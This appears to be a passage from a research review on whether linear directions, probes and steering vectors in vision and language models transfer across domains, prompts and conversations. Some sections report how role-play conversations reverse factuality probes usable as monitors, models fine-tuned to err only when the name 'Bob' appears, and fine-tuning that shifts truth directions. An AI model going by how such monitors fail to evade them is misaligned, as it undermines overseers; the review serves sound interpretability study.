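A failed test is also weak evidence that two directions are unrelated. Each attribute had 30 images per value in each domain, while counting had 100, so a weak alignment was harder to detect for the dry-to-wet direction than for the 2-to-3 direction.

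Even if a shared direction aligns better than random pairs do, it may not represent the concept. Three dots, spheres or fingers usually cover more of a picture than two, so a direction for covered area could be mistaken for one for number. Digits are a more informative test because a written 3 doesn't contain three of anything. In the DINOv3 model that Sonthalia and colleagues show in detail, which learned without captions, the step from 2 to 3 aligned detectably among dots, fingers and spheres but never with digits. In the CLIP and SigLIP models it aligned with digits too, which is better evidence of an abstract "three". A stricter baseline would use pairs that differ in covered area but not in number.

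### How the pairing affects the scores

Imperfect pairs change the individual displacements that the researchers compare with the estimated direction, but not the direction itself, which is still the difference of means.

Suppose the step from 2 to 3 always moves the activation by exactly 1 in the same direction, but paired images also differ in handwriting, which moves it by 2 at right angles. The cosine is then 1/√5, or about 0.45, even though the concept's direction is consistent. The supervised model happened to score 0.45 on digits. A middling score can therefore come from poorly matched pairs, an inconsistent direction or both.

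Poor pairs lower the scores between domains in the same way. If the leftover differences are unrelated to the directions being compared, we can roughly correct for them by dividing each score between domains by the score that the test domain's own direction gets. For CLIP, the direction from dots scored 0.29 on spheres, where the direction from spheres scored 0.72, a ratio of 0.40. Going from spheres to dots gives 0.21/0.51, or 0.41. The close agreement suggests the correction is reasonable. By this estimate, CLIP's counting directions have cosines of about 0.15 to 0.4 with one another, and the best pair in SigLIP reaches about 0.7, so the directions are related but not identical.

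Matching can also inflate the score within a domain. The total agreement between different displacements is

Σ Δₖ·Δⱼ (over k ≠ j) = ‖Σ Δₖ‖² − Σ ‖Δₖ‖².

The first term on the right is the same for every pairing, and choosing close pairs shrinks the second. Matched displacements would therefore agree slightly even if the labels were random, and the unmatched pairs in the baseline don't correct for this. The effect is probably small. With 100 pairs and matching that cuts squared distances by 30%, it would add roughly 0.04, which is far too little to explain within-domain scores of 0.45 or more but could change the result of a borderline test. Shuffling the labels within each domain and repeating the matching would give a fairer baseline.

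### Supervised and caption-trained models

The supervised model failed 8 of the 12 comparisons between domains for the change from 2 to 3, and 11 of 12 for the change from clean to dirty. The CLIP model passed all 12 for counting and failed one for cleanliness. But its counting scores were 0.08 to 0.29 between domains, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within domains, so passing every test did not mean that it had a single counting direction shared by all domains.

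Models with higher scores within domains also tended to have higher scores between them. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was positive for all ten concepts, ranging from 0.38 to 0.89. For the concept "2 to 3" it was 0.68, so in about 84% of pairs of models, the one with the higher score within domains also had the higher score between them. Sonthalia and colleagues interpret this as a trend towards more abstract representations in current models, but they do not claim that linearity within domains causes linearity between them.

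Some of this correlation may come from how the scores are calculated. If a model discards more irrelevant detail in an image, its representations of paired images differ less in other respects, and both scores rise even if the angles between the domains' directions stay the same. The corrected ratios would better test whether the directions are converging.

Cosines are also only an indirect guide to whether a probe will transfer, as the truth probes showed. Sonthalia and colleagues tested transfer by using a direction from one domain to classify images in another. Models with higher global scores tended to be more accurate, with τ between 0.53 and 0.77 for the three concepts they plotted. They set the threshold using ten labelled images from the new domain, so this tests the direction, not the original threshold. It also doesn't show whether pooled training would find a shared probe.

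### Why a random network can pass a probe test

A successful linear probe may reveal little about how a network organises its activations. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain why a probe can do well even on an untrained network. Each unit in such a network computes an arbitrary curved function of the input. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these functions, and with enough of them the sum can approximate almost any smooth quantity. They prove that, for a broad class of quantities, a finite number of random units is enough to reach a given accuracy, and that this number grows in proportion to the number of quantities to be read.

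A probe can therefore succeed on a wide network whether the factors (the quantities that vary in the images, such as an object's position) account for most of the variation in the activations or are only a few of the many things that can be read from largely unrelated variation. For example, suppose an activation has 1,000 coordinates of equal variance, two of which hold an object's position, while the rest are unrelated to it. A probe can read the position perfectly, even though position accounts for only 0.2% of the variance.

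Kutluozen and colleagues propose three measurements to distinguish these cases. The first, reverse predictivity, runs the probe backwards and predicts the activation f from the factors z:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f − f̂(z)‖² / E‖f − f̄‖².

Here f̂(z) is the best linear prediction, f̄ is the average activation, and E is the average over images. In the example with 1,000 coordinates, R²_rev is 0.002. With r independent factors, R²_rev can't exceed the share of variance in the activation's r largest principal components, so they also report it as a fraction of that upper bound.

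Spectral concentration measures whether the factors lie along the main directions of variation. It takes the r largest principal components, scales them to equal variance, and averages the share of each one's variance that the factors explain linearly. The remaining measurement, transfer, is how well a probe fitted on images in one visual style works on images in another.

They tried the measurements on a small network whose input was two numbers scrambled by 256 fixed random cosine functions. When the network had random weights and about 100 units, a probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly. At 1,024 units, R²_rev was only about 0.2 for the random network. It was 0.99 for a network trained to report the two numbers with a penalty on large weights, and 0.78 for one trained without the penalty. A probe recovered both numbers perfectly from all three networks. The penalty makes the network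 less likely to store the numbers in faint directions, because reading a faint direction requires large weights.

The other two measurements distinguished the trained networks from the random one less well at this width. Spectral concentration was close to 1 for both trained networks, but it had risen to 0.71 for the random one. When Kutluozen and colleagues fitted probes on numbers near zero and tested them on larger ones, the probes did nearly as well on wide random networks as on trained ones.

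### The same cartoon in two styles

The experiments on pretrained encoders used SVG-World, a set of computer-drawn scenes with four people and two animals. Each arrangement of figures can appear in an underwater style or a Western style, with 10,000 images per style. The probes had to recover the 12 numbers that give the figures' positions.

On DINOv3-B, with activations averaged over the image, the correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.91 within a style and 0.65 across styles. For an untrained copy of the network, it was 0.51 and 0.23. Kutluozen and colleagues stress that the advantage of pretraining stayed at about 0.4, but the pretrained network's own correlation dropped by 0.26. Their conclusion that the directions transfer as cleanly as they exist within one style therefore goes too far. The scale of the predictions didn't transfer at all. After recalibration on half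 the images in the new style, predictions from a single summary activation per image explained 16% of the variation in position in one direction of transfer and 31% in the other.

The table compares six encoders using that summary activation, with the untrained version of each in brackets.

| Encoder | Probe R² within a style | Reverse R² | Correlation across styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 (0.45) | 0.26 (0.02) | 0.47 (0.09) |
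| DINOv3, base | 0.91 (0.66) | 0.19 (0.02) | 0.46 (0.10) |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 (0.74) | 0.17 (0.02) | 0.48 (0.06) |
| DINOv2, base | 0.91 (0.58) | 0.22 (0.03) | 0.34 (0.07) |
| DeiT, supervised | 0.89 (0.55) | 0.19 (0.02) | 0.26 (0.02) |
| CLIP | 0.87 (0.45) | 0.17 (0.02) | 0.34 (0.31) |

The encoders score about equally well within a style but differ considerably across styles. As measured by reverse predictivity, the positions account for far more variance after pretraining, though still only about a quarter to two fifths of the ceiling. Spectral concentration was 0.21 to 0.27 for the pretrained networks and at most 0.04 for the untrained ones. In photographs of celebrities, the results were similar for 40 yes/no attributes, which reached 28% to 36% of the ceiling after pretraining and 7% to 11% without training.

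Kutluozen and colleagues note that a network can represent a concept faithfully and still score low if it encodes the concept along a curve. Suppose an activation stores the time of day perfectly as a point on a circle. Predicting that point linearly from the hours since midnight gives an R²_rev of only 0.30, while predicting it from the sine and cosine of the time gives 1. In two of their six comparisons on standard image sets, a similar choice of how to describe the concept changed whether the pretrained or the untrained network scored higher.

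High scores can also be misleading. On dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes on a plain background, the untrained DINOv3 network had an R²_rev of 0.61, while the pretrained one had 0.09. A few factors account for much of the variation in these images, so a network that barely transforms them can score well without learning anything.

Of the three measurements, only transfer directly tests whether a direction works on unfamiliar inputs. A concept can account for very little of the variance and still have the same direction on every input. Kutluozen and colleagues expect steering with directions from low-scoring representations to work on familiar inputs and less well on unfamiliar ones, but they haven't tested this.

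Directions can work well when the images change less than they do in SVG-World. In *Seeing Is Not Addressing*, Jeon, Yang and colleagues (2026) computed directions for surface patterns such as "striped" from computer-drawn objects. They added these directions to image-search text queries and tested the queries on objects with new viewpoints, lighting and backgrounds. Across seven models, the average retrieval score for patterns rose from 0.567 to 0.862, where 1 is perfect. The visual cue for a pattern stays much the same across these changes, as it does for wrinkles or the shape of a horse.

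### Scale, captions and varied training images

Larger models did not have more transferable directions in SVG-World. From the small to the large DINOv3, the correlation across styles stayed between 0.46 and 0.48 while R²_rev fell. This result covers only one family of models and one kind of concept, but it is a reason not to expect scale alone to make directions more transferable.

The evidence on caption training is mixed. Caption-trained models had the most widely shared counting directions, but in SVG-World CLIP barely beat its untrained version across styles. Captions often mention how many things are in a picture but seldom say exactly where they are, which might explain the difference. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) measured how much of an activation they could explain as a sum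 of separate vectors for shape, colour and so on. If such a sum were exact, the step from red to blue would be the same for every shape. The sum explained 40% to 60% of the variance in pretrained networks, compared with 12% to 42% in a random one. CLIP and SigLIP, which are trained on captions, scored about the same as DINO models, which are not.

Comparisons of finished models can't separate the training method from the training images, because CLIP models have usually seen far more varied pictures than supervised ones. Experiments that train new networks can, and they point to variety. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained networks to recognise two properties at once, such as colour and shape, while showing them only some of the combinations. Four times as many images of the same combinations still left accuracy 60% to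 80% lower on unseen ones. With more combinations, the networks went through three stages:

- Below about 10% of combinations, they relied on misleading cues and did no better than chance on new combinations.
- From about 25% to 75%, a probe could read both properties, but the step for one still depended on the other.
- Above 75%, the sum of separate vectors explained more than 80% of the variance, and accuracy on new combinations exceeded 90% on most datasets.

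A probe fitted on every combination was already performing well while the directions were still inconsistent, so good local readouts can appear before global directions do.

In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP on 57 million captioned natural images, with almost no drawings or paintings. Its average accuracy on drawings, paintings and similar images was 18%. When they replaced 13 million of the training images with such pictures, that accuracy rose to 41%, while accuracy on natural images hardly changed. CLIP models trained only on natural images had a similar disadvantage with training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. The study measured accuracy rather than directions, but its results show that neither captions nor more photographs gave CLIP a representation that worked equally well for drawings.

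Training on varied styles can also help a model recognize objects in a style missing from its training data. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, raised CLIP's accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1% by adding clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, to the training data. Training on sketches of the tested objects gave 44.3%. Supervised classifiers also improved with the added styles but remained less accurate than CLIP. Kempf and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to show that the more varied training increased the overlap between the features CLIP used for the same object in different styles, by about 4 percentage points for sketches and 7 for clip art.

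The exception was Quickdraw, a collection of very rough doodles. CLIP recognised 51% of doodles when its training data included other doodles of the same object, and under 2% when it didn't. Kempf and colleagues suspected that captions naming the style led CLIP to represent doodles separately from other images, so they removed the style from the captions. The final activations for doodles moved closer to those for other images, but accuracy on objects CLIP hadn't seen as doodles was still below 1%. The network's middle layers continued to process doodles differently from other images.

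## Testing a direction when the prompt or conversation changes

A language model's activations depend on the text so far. To isolate the effect of the earlier conversation, a researcher can keep a question and its answers fixed, change only the text before them, and check whether a direction still separates the right answers from the wrong ones.

### The opposite-day test

Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran this kind of test in early 2026, mainly with Gemma 3 27B, a chat model with 27 billion parameters. They showed the model each of their balanced yes/no questions twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation at the answer. This gave them one activation for the right answer and one for the wrong answer, regardless of which one the model would have chosen. They then fitted a logistic regression on 90% of the general questions, with no other text in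 the prompt, and called the result a "factuality" direction.

To follow the direction through a conversation, they computed a margin score:

margin = Σ [ φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻) ], summed over the questions q.

Here a⁺ is the factually correct answer, a⁻ is the incorrect one, and φ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability. If the correct answer scores 3 and the incorrect one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, the question adds −3. A change that raises or lowers both scores equally cancels out, so the margin measures the direction independently of the threshold. In one of the conversations, all the answers shifted towards the "non-factual" side, which could have distorted a measure based on a fixed threshold.

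The opposite-day prompt has three exchanges. In the first, the user announces that it is opposite day, and the scripted model plays along by denying it. In the other two, the model answers questions falsely, and in one it claims that the Earth is larger than the Sun. The gap between right and wrong answers to the held-out questions shrank substantially after the announcement and reversed after the false answers. A direction fitted to separate ethical from unethical answers also reversed. Both results recurred in Qwen3 14B, with more noise.

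Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the original direction failed to transfer because it was fitted only on ordinary prompts. Chat models learn to answer factually, so in those prompts the factual answer is also the one the model is supposed to give, and a probe can't separate the two properties. They therefore refitted the direction, adding an opposite-day version of each general training question and labelling the answers by the facts. The new direction worked both with and without the opposite-day prompt, so this was not the fully reversed arrangement in which no linear readout can serve both domains.

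### Conversations that reverse the refitted direction

The refitted direction then failed in longer conversations. Lampinen and colleagues used two scripts that Gemma had not written. In one, taken from earlier research, a model discusses its own consciousness. The other is a role-play in which a model explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The researchers replayed each script as though Gemma had written it, and tested the direction on general questions and on questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

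The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same throughout. For questions on the topic it became negative, which put the factually correct answers on the "non-factual" side. The original direction behaved much the same way as the refitted one. The researchers had chosen the layer partly for its performance on general questions in these same conversations, which biases the result towards stability on those questions. However, the pattern was similar in all the layers where the probe could reliably detect factuality, starting about a third of the way through the network.

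They also measured how often Gemma itself answered correctly:

| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

These accuracies are for the model's answers, not the probe's. In the two conversations, the margin changed with the accuracy. It stayed positive on general facts, which Gemma still answered correctly, and became negative on the topics where Gemma now answered mostly wrongly. On opposite day, the refitted direction still separated right answers from wrong ones, even though Gemma's answers were mostly wrong.

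The chakra result is the more convincing of the two reversals. The "correct" answers about consciousness are open to dispute because nobody can check whether a language model has qualia, and the researchers included the chakra conversation because its answers should be less ambiguous. The question set for each topic may also be small. The three percentages for consciousness, for example, match 19, 10 and 8 correct answers out of 22.

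### Roles, stories and model size

Replaying a script is artificial, so Lampinen and colleagues reused only the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies. The direction reversed in much the same way. They also tested a scripted debate between two copies of a model, one arguing that they are conscious and the other that they are not. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side the model was arguing.

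A single exchange could partly undo a reversal. At the end of the chakra conversation, the researchers added a message asking the model to review its earlier responses for problems, and a scripted reply criticising them. The margin for chakra questions moved substantially back towards the correct answers but stayed below zero. The margin for general questions unexpectedly fell, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

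Stories had a much weaker effect. The margin hardly changed when the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model supplied one about a civilisation inside the Sun. It changed somewhat more after a story about a language model named Gemma that became conscious, but still much less than after the conversations. False claims in the earlier text are not enough to reverse the direction. It seems to matter whether the model commits to those claims in its own turns, although two stories are weak evidence for a general rule.

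The reversals were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, and the 4-billion-parameter model showed little reliable change. The smallest model may have been worse at following a long conversation. Either way, a direction that is stable in a small model may not be stable in a larger one from the same family.

Finding the direction without labels didn't help. Lampinen and colleagues tried Contrast-Consistent Search, which looks for a direction that classifies the "yes" and "no" answers to each question consistently. They ran it 100 times and kept the 70 directions that correctly classified at least 90% of general questions asked with no earlier text. After a conversation, these directions often did worse than chance even on general questions.

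### A change of meaning or a wrong label?

The reversals may mean that the direction represented factuality at first and later came to represent something else. The direction may instead have always represented what counts as correct in the model's current role, in which case "factuality" was the wrong label.

The refit does not rule out a wrong label, because it separated the facts from the expected answer but not from what the role accepts as true. Someone playing the opposite-day game says that the Earth is larger than the Sun while knowing that it isn't, whereas a spiritual teacher who makes claims about chakras believes them. The table applies this distinction to factually correct answers.

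| Situation | Does the role accept it as true? | Would the role give this answer? | Side of the refitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| General fact, no earlier text | yes | yes | factual |
| General fact, opposite day | yes | no | factual |
| General fact, chakra conversation | yes | yes | factual |
| Chakra question, chakra conversation | no | no | non-factual |

The direction matches what the role accepts in every row, though the opposite-day row does so by construction. The other results also fit, because the debate changes which claims the role accepts, and an author can write a story without accepting anything in it. Lampinen and colleagues also think role-play describes their findings better than a change in the model's knowledge or beliefs.

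Their steering experiment is harder to explain as a labelling mistake. They fitted a different direction, using the activation just before the answer, to predict whether the true answer was "yes". The training data again included opposite-day prompts. Adding this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to chakra questions when there was no earlier text, but more likely to answer "no" after the chakra conversation. If the direction had always meant "my current role would accept a yes", adding it should have favoured "yes" in both cases.

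The steering result is limited, however, because the experiment tested a different direction from the one that reversed in the probe results, and a model may not use a direction that a probe can read. The steering direction's effect on consciousness questions also stayed much the same before and after the consciousness conversation. The evidence therefore favours the explanation that the factuality probe was mislabelled, while the steering direction's effect probably did change.

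The remedy depends on which reading is right. If the label was wrong, adding training examples in which a role rejects the truth should give a better direction. This may work, since the probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained to separate truth from compliance also worked on role-played characters. If the direction's meaning changes, a monitor may need a different probe for each kind of role. Refitting on several role-play conversations and testing on a new role would help decide between the two readings. Lampinen and colleagues added only opposite-day examples.

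They list several other limitations. Each conversation needs its own set of questions, so they tested only a few conversations and a few concepts. They measured factuality after the answer, so they had no straightforward way to check whether the direction influences that answer. Asking the question may itself change the role the model is playing. They also haven't identified the mechanism behind the reversals.

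### Historical figures and political personas

A truth probe does not always track the beliefs of the character a model is playing. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin. They compared statements the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", with statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Both kinds are false by modern standards. If the probe tracked the character's beliefs, the statements the character would have believed should have moved to the true side.

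With a detailed prompt, the model identified itself as the character every time, but the statements the character believed still scored close to the ones it rejected, with a small gap in the expected direction for all 15 characters. Sturgeon and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 300 in-character answers for each character. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, this raised the believed statements by only 0.05. When challenged, the fine-tuned models defended the believed statements 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements the character would have accepted.

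They also report that the direction separating believed from rejected falsehoods has a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the truth direction, and conclude that the two are distinct. Nearly orthogonal probes can still agree, so their scores are better evidence than the cosine similarity.

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) found in *Persona Perspectives* that a one-sentence prompt was enough to change the outputs of truth probes. They fitted probes for truth and morality on uncontroversial statements with no system prompt, then told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. On new uncontroversial statements, the probes stayed accurate under both personas, except for a truth probe built on sparse autoencoder features, whose accuracy fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona.

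On controversial statements, the probes' outputs changed with the persona. For factual claims usually endorsed by liberals, logistic regression gave a median probability of being true of 86% without a persona, 98% with the liberal persona, and well below 50% with the conservative one. For moral positions usually endorsed by conservatives, the median probability of being acceptable ranged across probes from 3% to 21% with the liberal persona and from 67% to 97% with the conservative one. But the probes classified many factual claims associated with conservatives as untrue under both personas. The model's answers were similar. It rarely denied climate change, even with the conservative persona.

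The type of statement may explain why the two studies differ. Training texts contain conflicting claims about abortion, election fraud and chakras, but very few still claim that the aether exists. A role may therefore move contested claims easily but barely move settled facts. The comparison by Kozlowski and colleagues supports this most directly, because it used the same model, probes and prompts for both kinds of statement. This difference between contested claims and settled facts would also explain why Lampinen's general questions held up while the chakra questions did not.

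Even when a prompt makes a model give wrong answers, the right ones may still be readable from its activations. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors on mathematics questions only if the prompt contained the name "Bob". Simple probes could still recover the correct answers in those cases, even for problems harder than those used to train them.

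### Does context turn the truth direction?

In these experiments, the probe stays fixed while the statements' activations move relative to it. Context can also rotate the direction that runs from false to true. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured this rotation for individual statements in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They prompted each model to support or dispute a statement, then subtracted the activation for the factually wrong choice from the activation for the right one. They did this with and without a background passage and measured the angle between the two resulting vectors.

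The vectors were nearly at right angles in the early layers and much closer together in the middle layers, though the average angle never fell to zero. In later layers, the average angle levelled off or rose again, depending on the dataset. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it.

This suggests that context changes the direction, but probably by less than the measured angles. Each vector comes from a single pair of prompts, so it also includes other differences between the two choices. Unrelated noise in two vectors makes them look less aligned than the underlying directions are. The contradictory passages were also longer than the passages that agreed with the model, averaging 82 words against 51, which might account for part of the difference between the two groups.

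### Steering under a changed prompt

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) carried out the standard early study of how well steering directions work when the prompt changes. They argued that most earlier evidence for the linear representation hypothesis came from in-domain tests and therefore showed only local linearity. Almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. They interpreted the hypothesis as the stronger claim that a direction works globally, which researchers can test by steering under new prompts.

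"Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors" tests steering vectors in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, using 40 datasets of questions with two possible answers. Most of the datasets are about a trait such as seeking power, holding liberal views or being interested in science. One answer to each question shows the trait, and whether it is labelled A or B is random. The steering vector is the difference between the mean activations for answers that show the trait and answers that don't.

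To measure the effect, they added λ times the vector for seven values of λ between −1.5 and 1.5, and each time recorded the log-odds of the answer that showed the trait over the other answer. Steerability is the slope of the line that best fits the log-odds against λ. A slope of 1 means raising λ by 1 multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7, and a negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the trait.

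A vector's average effect can be positive even when the vector backfires on many questions. For example, if the slope is 3 for half the questions and −1 for the other half, the average is 1. In several datasets, the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on nearly half the questions, even without a change of prompt. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) cites two other evaluations that found similarly unreliable effects.

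Tan and colleagues traced some of this variation to the answer format. In many datasets, a vector worked better when the answer showing the trait was "Yes" or had a particular letter. Randomising the letters keeps the difference between A and B out of the average vector, but it doesn't guarantee that the vector will work equally well for both letters, so balanced training data cannot fix the problem.

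The researchers changed the prompts by adding a sentence, in the system prompt or the user's message, that encouraged or discouraged the trait. For the belief that humans are not watching the model, for example, the sentence was "You believe you are not being watched by humans" or its opposite. In the hardest tests, they fitted the vector with a system prompt that encouraged the trait and applied it when the user's message discouraged it, or the other way round.

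Vectors that worked well in-domain usually worked well under the new prompts. Across datasets, the rank correlation between in-domain and out-of-domain steerability was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Steering was somewhat weaker on average under the new prompts, particularly in Qwen. Rank correlation doesn't measure this drop because it compares only the order of the scores.

### Different vectors with the same effect

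Tan and colleagues held that steering vectors can generalise well only if representations are globally linear. Later results suggest a looser requirement. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed vectors from seven types of prompt for each of 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. The vectors for the same behaviour pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well.

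A vector can work under a new prompt even if a vector fitted to that prompt would be quite different. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but if the later layers weight the activation by (1, 0), adding either vector raises the result by 1. Successful transfer therefore shows that the vectors share a component that affects the behaviour, but not that the concept has a single direction. Successful detection doesn't guarantee that a direction affects the behaviour, since the general truth directions that worked well as probes steered worse than specific ones.

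Agarwal, Navani and Barez (2025), in *Context Matters*, take up the same problem for probing and steering together, across a range of scenarios.

### Warning signs before and after a change of prompt

In Braun's work, steering was less reliable when the displacements between paired training examples had low cosine similarity with their average, the steering vector. A researcher can check for this warning sign using only the data that produced the vector. The similarity measure is close to the direction consistency score that Sonthalia and colleagues used for images.

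The other sign is poor separation, meaning that the activations for the two kinds of answer overlap when projected onto the steering vector. Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight line is a bad approximation to how the model represents the behaviour. These results come from one model. In-domain and out-of-domain steerability are strongly correlated, so a vector that fails either check is probably a poor choice under a new prompt too. However, passing both doesn't show that the vector will still work under the new prompt.

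Checking whether a new prompt changes a model's behaviour requires running the model with that prompt. Tan and colleagues compared the unsteered model's behaviour under the old and new prompts. The more it differed, the worse a steering vector fitted under the old prompt tended to do compared with one fitted under the new prompt. The rank correlations were weak, at −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. This result is inconvenient because people usually want to steer a model when a prompt has made it behave in a way they don't like.

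Another option is to fit a new vector under the new prompt and compare it with the old one. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* does this for traits such as assertiveness and finds that differences between the vectors correspond to differences in steering and in how well probes work. Kozlowski and colleagues studied the side effects of steering, such as whether adding a "soft" direction makes a model more likely to rate words as good. Each persona's side effects correlated more strongly with the cosine similarities between its own concept directions than with those between the other persona's (0.74 against 0.57 for the conservative persona, and 0.59 against 0.44 for the liberal one).

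Cosine similarity between steering vectors doesn't reliably predict whether steering will work. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested vectors meant to make models acknowledge a cue in the prompt when they write out their reasoning. In Gemma 3 12B, a vector from one dataset worked on others even though it didn't align with the vectors from those datasets. In Qwen 3.5 9B, the vectors from different datasets were moderately aligned, but steering had no effect.

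Measuring a direction's effect at several steering strengths and prompt lengths may be more useful than measuring it at only one of each. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) varied the steering strength and the number of examples in the prompt. A formula with four parameters, fitted separately for each model and dataset, predicted the model's answer probabilities on held-out data with an average correlation of 0.98. The effect of steering can therefore depend on the earlier text and still be predictable, at least in settings where someone has already measured it.

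### When the model changes instead of the prompt

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, can also change a concept's direction. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared a small model, Qwen3 0.6B, with a public version further trained this way. The concept was whether a prompt called for reasoning, as in a mathematics problem, or for recalling a fact. A probe fitted on each version's own activations separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of 1.00. But the difference-of-means directions from the two versions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.45, with a low of 0.17 in the middle layers.

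Nabi concludes that the information was still present but the direction representing it had changed. The perfect scores are weak evidence about reasoning, because a classifier using only the words in the prompt reached an AUROC of 0.99. The experiment also compares the old and new directions by angle, which doesn't show whether the old direction would still have worked.

Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on bad medical advice, which can make a model behave badly in many unrelated areas. After fine-tuning, the truth direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with the original. A probe refitted to the fine-tuned model showed that false statements denying or excusing historical atrocities had moved towards the true side, and the original probe showed a shift at least as large.

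## Testing two features together: gender and profession

Most transfer tests examine one concept in a new setting, but predicting what a model will do often requires two concepts, such as a person's gender and profession. Lee and colleagues describe a hypothetical gender feature that stops corresponding to gender when the text concerns someone's profession. They call this "the most extreme scenario" and did not find such a feature in any model. They use the example to argue that interpreted features need evidence of robustness before anyone relies on them.

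### The argument behind the example

In support, Lee and colleagues cite the 2024 essay in which Lewis Smith separated the weak and strong forms of the linear representation hypothesis. Smith argues that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, and that this use can vary. Labelling a sparse autoencoder's entries by the inputs that activate them most treats each label as fixed. Smith had noticed a problem with this in small language models. Some entries indicated whether a noun was singular or plural in sentences with a relative clause, but many of them seemed to have a narrower role when judged by the texts that activated them most strongly.

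This is an argument about how to label features. The essay makes the gender scenario plausible but doesn't show that it happens, because it reports no experiment that fits a direction in one domain and tests it in another. If meaning depends on use, a feature could give the same scores in two contexts while later layers use it differently, and a probe would miss the difference.

### A neuron for "doctor" or for "male"

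Lee and colleagues give an example from translation in which a neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male", because all the doctors in the data are men and all the men are doctors. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". The English sentence doesn't specify the doctor's gender, but the Spanish one needs a gendered article, and the model picks the masculine "el". If the neuron that controls this choice responds to doctors, the model is choosing gender by profession, but if the neuron responds to men, the model is only expressing the person's gender.

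The table shows which sentences would decide, and adds another possibility, a neuron that needs both properties at once.

| Person in the sentence | "Doctor" neuron | "Male" neuron | "Male doctor" neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male doctor | active | active | active |
| Female doctor | active | silent | silent |
| Male nurse | silent | active | silent |
| Female nurse | silent | silent | silent |

Testing female doctors alone is not enough, because a silent neuron could be either "male" or "male doctor". Male nurses tell those two apart.

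The test sentences also have to state the person's gender, for example with "he" or "she". In the original sentence, a "male" neuron would be active too if an earlier part of the model had assumed that the doctor was a man. Lee and colleagues note that if a "male" neuron helped choose the article, that would not imply bias. Bias could still lie in whatever activated the neuron.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) created a real case of this problem in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a linear classifier on activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. The classifier mostly learned gender. On a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations of gender and profession, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession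 61.9% of the time.

They then traced the classifier's accuracy to 67 sparse autoencoder features and inspected each one by hand, using the general text that activated it. They removed the 55 features they judged irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women. The classifier's accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and the share of its predictions that matched gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance.

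The researchers used no labelled examples of female professors or male nurses to choose the features. Labels based on general text therefore predicted the results for new combinations of gender and profession fairly well. This is the opposite of Lee and colleagues' extreme scenario. Accuracy for the worst of the four groups was still only 76.0%, though retraining the classifier without the removed features raised it to 89.0%. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the task on three language models, and its own method also brings the match with gender close to 50%, using fewer features.

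### The two-by-two test

To test a gender direction together with a profession, a researcher measures its score for women and men, with and without the profession. Suppose that without a profession a woman scores +2 and a man −2, a gap of 4. The interaction is the change in that gap:

interaction = (woman nurse − man nurse) − (woman − man).

The table shows some of the things that mentioning "nurse" could do.

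| Effect of "nurse" | Woman | Man | Gap | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 to both scores | +3 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| Adds 3 to both scores | +5 | +1 | 4 | 0 |
| Halves the gap | +2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Removes the gap | +1 | +1 | 0 | −4 |
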